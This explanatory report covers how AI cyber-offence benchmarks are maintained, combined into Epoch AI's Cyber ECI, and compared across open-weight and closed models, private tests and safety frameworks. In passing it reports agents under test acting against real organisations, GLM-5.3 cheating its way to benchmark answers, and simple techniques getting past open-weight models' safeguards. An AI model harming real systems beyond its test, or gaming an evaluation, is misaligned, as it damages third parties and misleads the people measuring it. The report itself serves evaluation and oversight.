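Choosing a representative set of tasks for a security benchmark is harder than choosing the basket of goods for a price index. Statistics offices have surveys of what households buy, but there is no agreed record of how often defenders face each type of flaw. A benchmark's developers would have to decide how much weight to give a common mistake in small web applications and a rare one in an operating system. Two reasonable teams could make different choices and rank the same models differently.

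Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest a compromise that combines a stable set of tasks, which allows comparison over many years, with a changing set drawn from recent CVEs, current competitions and flaws in language models. If scores keep rising only on the stable set, models are probably learning the old tasks rather than getting better at security. The stable set will still saturate eventually and need to be replaced.

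A more radical option is to test agents on real systems in current use, as bug bounty programs do with people. This would keep the tasks up to date automatically, but the test conditions would not be repeatable and the agents could harm the systems. In July 2026, agents under test acted against real organisations, which strengthens the objection about harm.

The second is to have agents find and patch flaws in the latest software and turn those flaws into tasks for other agents, so that the test gets harder as the agents improve. This risks circularity, because if the agent that writes the tasks overlooks a type of flaw, the benchmark will lack it, and a tested agent with the same blind spot will score higher than it should. Using several models to write the tasks would reduce this bias but not remove it.

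### Who pays for upkeep

Most of the expense is expert work. A full run of the Inspect version of CyberSecEval 4 on five models would cost roughly $600, far less than the 5,000 hours of expert work that went into SRE-Bench. Replacing a quarter of SRE-Bench's programs each year would take about 1,250 hours at the original rate, which is most of one person's working year.

Companies pay for some suites, so upkeep depends on their priorities. Meta owns CyberSecEval, whose repository has had little activity in 2026. Collinear AI maintains CWE-bench and has a reason to keep it in good condition, because its business includes evaluations, training environments and training data for leading AI models. But this also means that the same company sells training material and runs the benchmark, so it matters that the private tasks never end up in its products.

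Academic groups often have less reason to keep maintaining a suite, because they can usually publish a paper on a new benchmark but not on a repaired one. CVE-Bench is an exception. Its developers have committed to fixing bugs and adding tasks, and they have made the environments about four times faster to set up. Public money sometimes helps. The UK AI Security Institute hosts Inspect Evals, and Steel.dev lists contributions to CVE-Bench from the institute's US counterpart.

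A well-run retirement includes an explanation and a recommended successor. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) provides both for a general programming benchmark. OpenAI had released the benchmark in August 2024 and dropped it 18 months later because models had seen the tasks in training and some of the tests were faulty. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Even testers who ignore such advice can learn from the explanation what is wrong with the old scores.

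Most suites have no official end. Their code stays online, and other people may adapt it, as Inspect Evals did with CyberSecEval. The adaptation then needs its own maintainers, and its scores may gradually diverge from the original's. Unmaintained suites can also stay in use for a long time. Abdelnabi and colleagues point to datasets from the 1990s for testing intrusion detection, the automatic recognition of attacks on a network. The datasets were obsolete within two years of their release, but researchers kept using them for more than a decade.

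## From benchmark scores to claims about real-world ability

Even a well-maintained benchmark measures only how well a model does on that benchmark's tasks, but policymakers and security teams want to know what the model could do to a real organisation. Researchers have tried to estimate this by combining many benchmarks into an index and by building more realistic tests, most of them private.

### Combining scores into an index

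A plain average of benchmark scores would depend on which tests each model had taken. A model tested only on Cybench would look far better than one tested only on ExploitGym. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids this by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions.

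Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for a model's predicted score on a benchmark:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. Software searches for the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. Epoch AI then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. An invented benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.1 would produce these scores:

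| Model's capability | Predicted score |
|---|---|
| 150 | 50% |
| 160 | 73% |
| 170 | 88% |
| 180 | 95% |

The curve flattens near the top, so a small error in a high score changes the capability estimate more. A lucky gain from 50% to 53% raises the estimate by about one point, while a lucky gain from 95% to 98% raises it by more than nine. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, the estimate is about five times as uncertain at a score of 95% as at a lower score. Epoch AI therefore calculates a model's index for a particular field only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks.

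The general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch AI added 34 and refitted the whole set to produce the Cyber ECI. For an earlier version, from June 2026, Epoch AI used about fifteen cyber tests and adjusted some scores to account for tasks that no model could solve. For example, the ExploitGym team privately estimated that 60% to 70% of the benchmark's vulnerabilities are exploitable with the defences off, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score. On that scale, GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% becomes about 65%.

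A single index score hides where a model is strong or weak. For example, GPT-5.5 ranks below Claude Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI but solved more of ExploitGym's kernel tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* makes a similar objection to the general index and estimates four abilities per model instead of one.

An index's rankings also depend on which tests it includes. Of the benchmarks in the June version, only CTI-REALM was explicitly about defence. By contrast, the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests models for defensive work, according to *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026). A company choosing a model for its security operations centre may therefore find that the two indices rank the candidates differently.

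The Cyber ECI also can't show whether cyber skills are improving faster than other skills, because Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. It can still show sudden jumps. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

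Attackers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones roughly measures how long defenders have to prepare.

Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight model on the Cyber ECI was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, has 157, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April, have 162 and 165. Any score from 157 to 165 would have placed GLM-5.3 between March and April, so the estimated lag of 6-7 months doesn't depend much on the exact score. However, Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

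*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July, compares models on the institute's own tests. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, from novice to expert level, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February.

AISI also ran the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. Based on the two results, AISI puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

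That range describes the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was new. But a full run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. Repeating an attack is little use, though, if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

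Other groups have reached similar estimates:

| Source | Basis of comparison | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| US government | Its own set of evaluations | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Lyptus Research | Length of task a model can complete | Several | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

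The US figure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the Lyptus figure. Lyptus used 291 tasks and measured difficulty by how long people need to complete them. It found that the length of task models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models with a lag of 5.7 months can handle tasks about half as long as the models they trail.

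These estimates agree well, but they aren't fully independent. The June version of Epoch AI's index included AISI's capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges, and two benchmarks that Lyptus had run. The estimates also cover different models, so the difference between AISI's estimate of four months and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven isn't evidence that the gap has widened.

A difference in scores can't simply be converted into the number of months one model is behind another. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and other models on ExploitBench. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. A single jump in ability can produce a gap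 this large, and a rival may make the same jump a few months later.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Claude Mythos 5. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that Kimi completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two. Both results are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 51%, so "comparable" is a fair description, but the test could easily have missed a real difference.

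Models that trail the frontier can still do damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

### What the open suites leave out

Suppose an intruder wants the borrowers' records from Shelfmark's library, and this time the records are on a separate server. The intruder has to get from the public catalogue to a staff computer and then to the server, perhaps over several days. Meanwhile, an administrator may notice the odd logins and reset the passwords. Knowing which employee can approve a new account, and whether that person is on holiday, would help the intruder.

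Open suites mostly omit the conditions an attacker would face in a real organisation. Their targets are usually single programs with a known flaw, and nobody responds to the attack. Some open benchmarks include some of these conditions. CTFExplorer, for example, has 40 services, but they don't form an organisation with staff and routines.

Long attacks are also harder to complete than their individual steps. If a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't recover from a failure, it has a 0.95^32, or about 19%, chance of completing them all. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%. Real agents can retry, so these figures are too low, but they show why a model may score high on short tasks but low on a whole campaign. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or repair their own mistakes.

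### Private and restricted tests

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers and governments, built CyScenarioBench to test them on whole attack campaigns. Its researchers study real incidents, record the choices the attackers faced, and build new simulated organisations around similar choices. Some include simulated employees who vary in how easily they are fooled, and monitoring tools that react to the intruder. Irregular acknowledges that the simulations remain artificial and that the benchmark does not yet fully cover teams of agents working together.

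Claude Mythos 5 completed the whole scenario in 36.7% of runs, Claude Mythos Preview in 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never did. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a later test, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. That 23% isn't comparable with the other figures, because a scenario counts even if the model failed it on every other attempt.

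Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models against unknown targets. The model faces a real phone, database or online service with its normal defences and no planted flaws. Irregular sets the starting position and the goal, such as reading a protected file, but not the route. A hidden value proves success, and other markers show partial progress.

Because nobody knows in advance whether a route exists, Irregular has to predict each challenge's difficulty and revise the prediction after seeing what models achieve. Failure on one challenge is weak evidence of a model's ability, so Irregular judges a model across the whole set. The systems also change, and a flaw that was unknown in June may be public by September. Irregular therefore compares models only if they ran on the same snapshot of the benchmark at the same time. The changing systems keep the benchmark current but make it poorly suited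 to measuring progress over the years.

| Test | What it adds | What is still missing | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber ranges | Long attacks across a network | Active defenders | Number of steps and runs, token limits, results |
| CyScenarioBench | Simulated staff, monitoring and a choice of routes | Teams of agents | General method, some success rates |
| FrontierCyber | Current real systems with no planted flaws | Penalties for being detected, which Irregular may add | General method, but no scores by model in the first announcement |

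Outsiders can't inspect a private benchmark's tasks, run them on another model, or check how a model reached its goal. Milner and colleagues could spot unearned flags only because they had the complete logs, and a similar fault in a private test could go unnoticed. Epoch AI had to ask Irregular whether different developers' CyScenarioBench scores were comparable, and Irregular said they were. For another private benchmark, from the security company XBOW, Epoch AI could not confirm any details beyond the published chart.

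Keeping a test secret does have a clear benefit, because models can use code they remember when a test is built on public code. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws the testers had inserted into open-source code. Remembered code helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving it an early clue and sometimes by confirming what it had already found. Irregular has also seen closed models use remembered code this way.

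### Safety frameworks and government testing

Large AI companies publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how companies use benchmarks within these frameworks. A company first works out who might misuse a model and what steps an attack would involve. It then identifies the steps where attackers usually get stuck, and may choose tests that show whether the model would help with those steps. If the results suggest that the model has reached a threshold set in advance, the company adds safeguards or restricts the release.

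Most frameworks have thresholds for giving significant help to people with little expertise and for carrying out a complete attack without human help. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". One of Meta's is the automated takeover of a company-sized network protected by good security practice. Amazon's is the ability to enable a moderately skilled person to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

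None of these thresholds is a benchmark score, so someone has to judge whether a model's scores amount to "significant" help. The Forum says that the word has no agreed definition and that how test results translate into risk is an open question. AISI's ranges come closer to testing Meta's threshold than any open benchmark does, but they lack active defenders, so they can't establish that a model would succeed against a well-protected company. The Forum's example of a benchmark to link to a cyber threat is SWE-bench Verified, which is a general programming test. OpenAI stopped using it at about the same time.

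Scores are more useful in frameworks for deciding when to test a model further. If a model repeatedly fails easy tasks in a generous set-up, that is a reason to think it is below the framework's threshold, while success on hard tasks is a reason to pay for expert testing.

Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* reported that US federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to establish a classified process for benchmarking leading models. There is no clear public record of whether they met the deadline or what the process contains. CAISI has continued to publish assessments of Chinese open-weight models, including one of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. These are useful to outsiders, but they don't show whether the classified process exists. If it does, it could use secret targets and knowledge of real attackers, but companies would have to accept results that no independent researcher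 can examine.

### Are public benchmarks useless?

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that by late 2025 his company had concluded that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Its agents had beaten all of them within four weeks. Slater wants tests that resemble real networks and measure how much effort an attack takes.

Slater is right that public benchmarks provide little evidence about attacks on defended networks. The claim of total saturation is weaker. Armadin used extra training and human expertise to reach its scores. This shows that a determined company can score well on these benchmarks, but not that the benchmarks had stopped distinguishing between ordinary models. ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out after Armadin reached its conclusion, and the best ExploitGym score four months later was only 42.4%. Armadin sells automated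 attack testing, so it benefits if customers distrust public scores.

Irregular also sells testing and has its own private benchmarks to promote, yet it calls controlled benchmarks essential because they are repeatable and have objective results. It says that even a saturated benchmark can confirm that a model has reached a certain level, show that an update has made a model worse, or compare smaller models. Cybench can no longer distinguish between the strongest models, but it clearly showed how training affected the much weaker Qwen3-32B.

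This is the more convincing position, largely because outsiders can check open benchmarks for errors. They found mistakes in CyberSOCEval and CyberGym because they could run the code and read the tasks. Private tests presumably contain mistakes too, but only their owners can find them. It is sensible for a developer or government deciding on a release to use both kinds and to investigate when the results differ.

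### Which claims a public score can support

Public scores can rank two models if both ran under the same conditions, neither is near the maximum, and the gap is larger than the margin of error. The exact version of each model also matters. In spring 2026, some people argued that GPT-5.5 was as good at cyber tasks as Claude Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that part of the confusion came from tests of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

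Scores show progress over time if the tasks and set-up stay the same and newer models haven't learned the answers. A change in set-up alone can greatly improve a model's results. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the rate of progress Lyptus measured, an improvement of that size would take about ten months.

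A properly checked success sets a lower bound on what a model can do with the tools and budget it was given. A failure is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because more money or a better harness might have changed the result. Memorised answers make the lower bound less reliable. For example, GLM-5.3's successes at finding inserted flaws don't show that it would find as many in code it had never seen.

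No public benchmark score is enough to support a claim about real-world risk, and evidence from real software is also hard to interpret. After Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 average that month and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that the programme included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise may reflect more searching rather than a model that is better at finding vulnerabilities. The model found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily checked file-transfer program.

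Risk also depends on who can use a model and what stops them from misusing it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests and never got past those of the Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but AISI had a similar experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which refused none of the institute's cyber tests. Each successful attack cost about $42. Claude Mythos 5 performs about as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same cyber ranges, but Anthropic can cut off anyone who misuses its model, while Kimi's developer, Moonshot, cannot.
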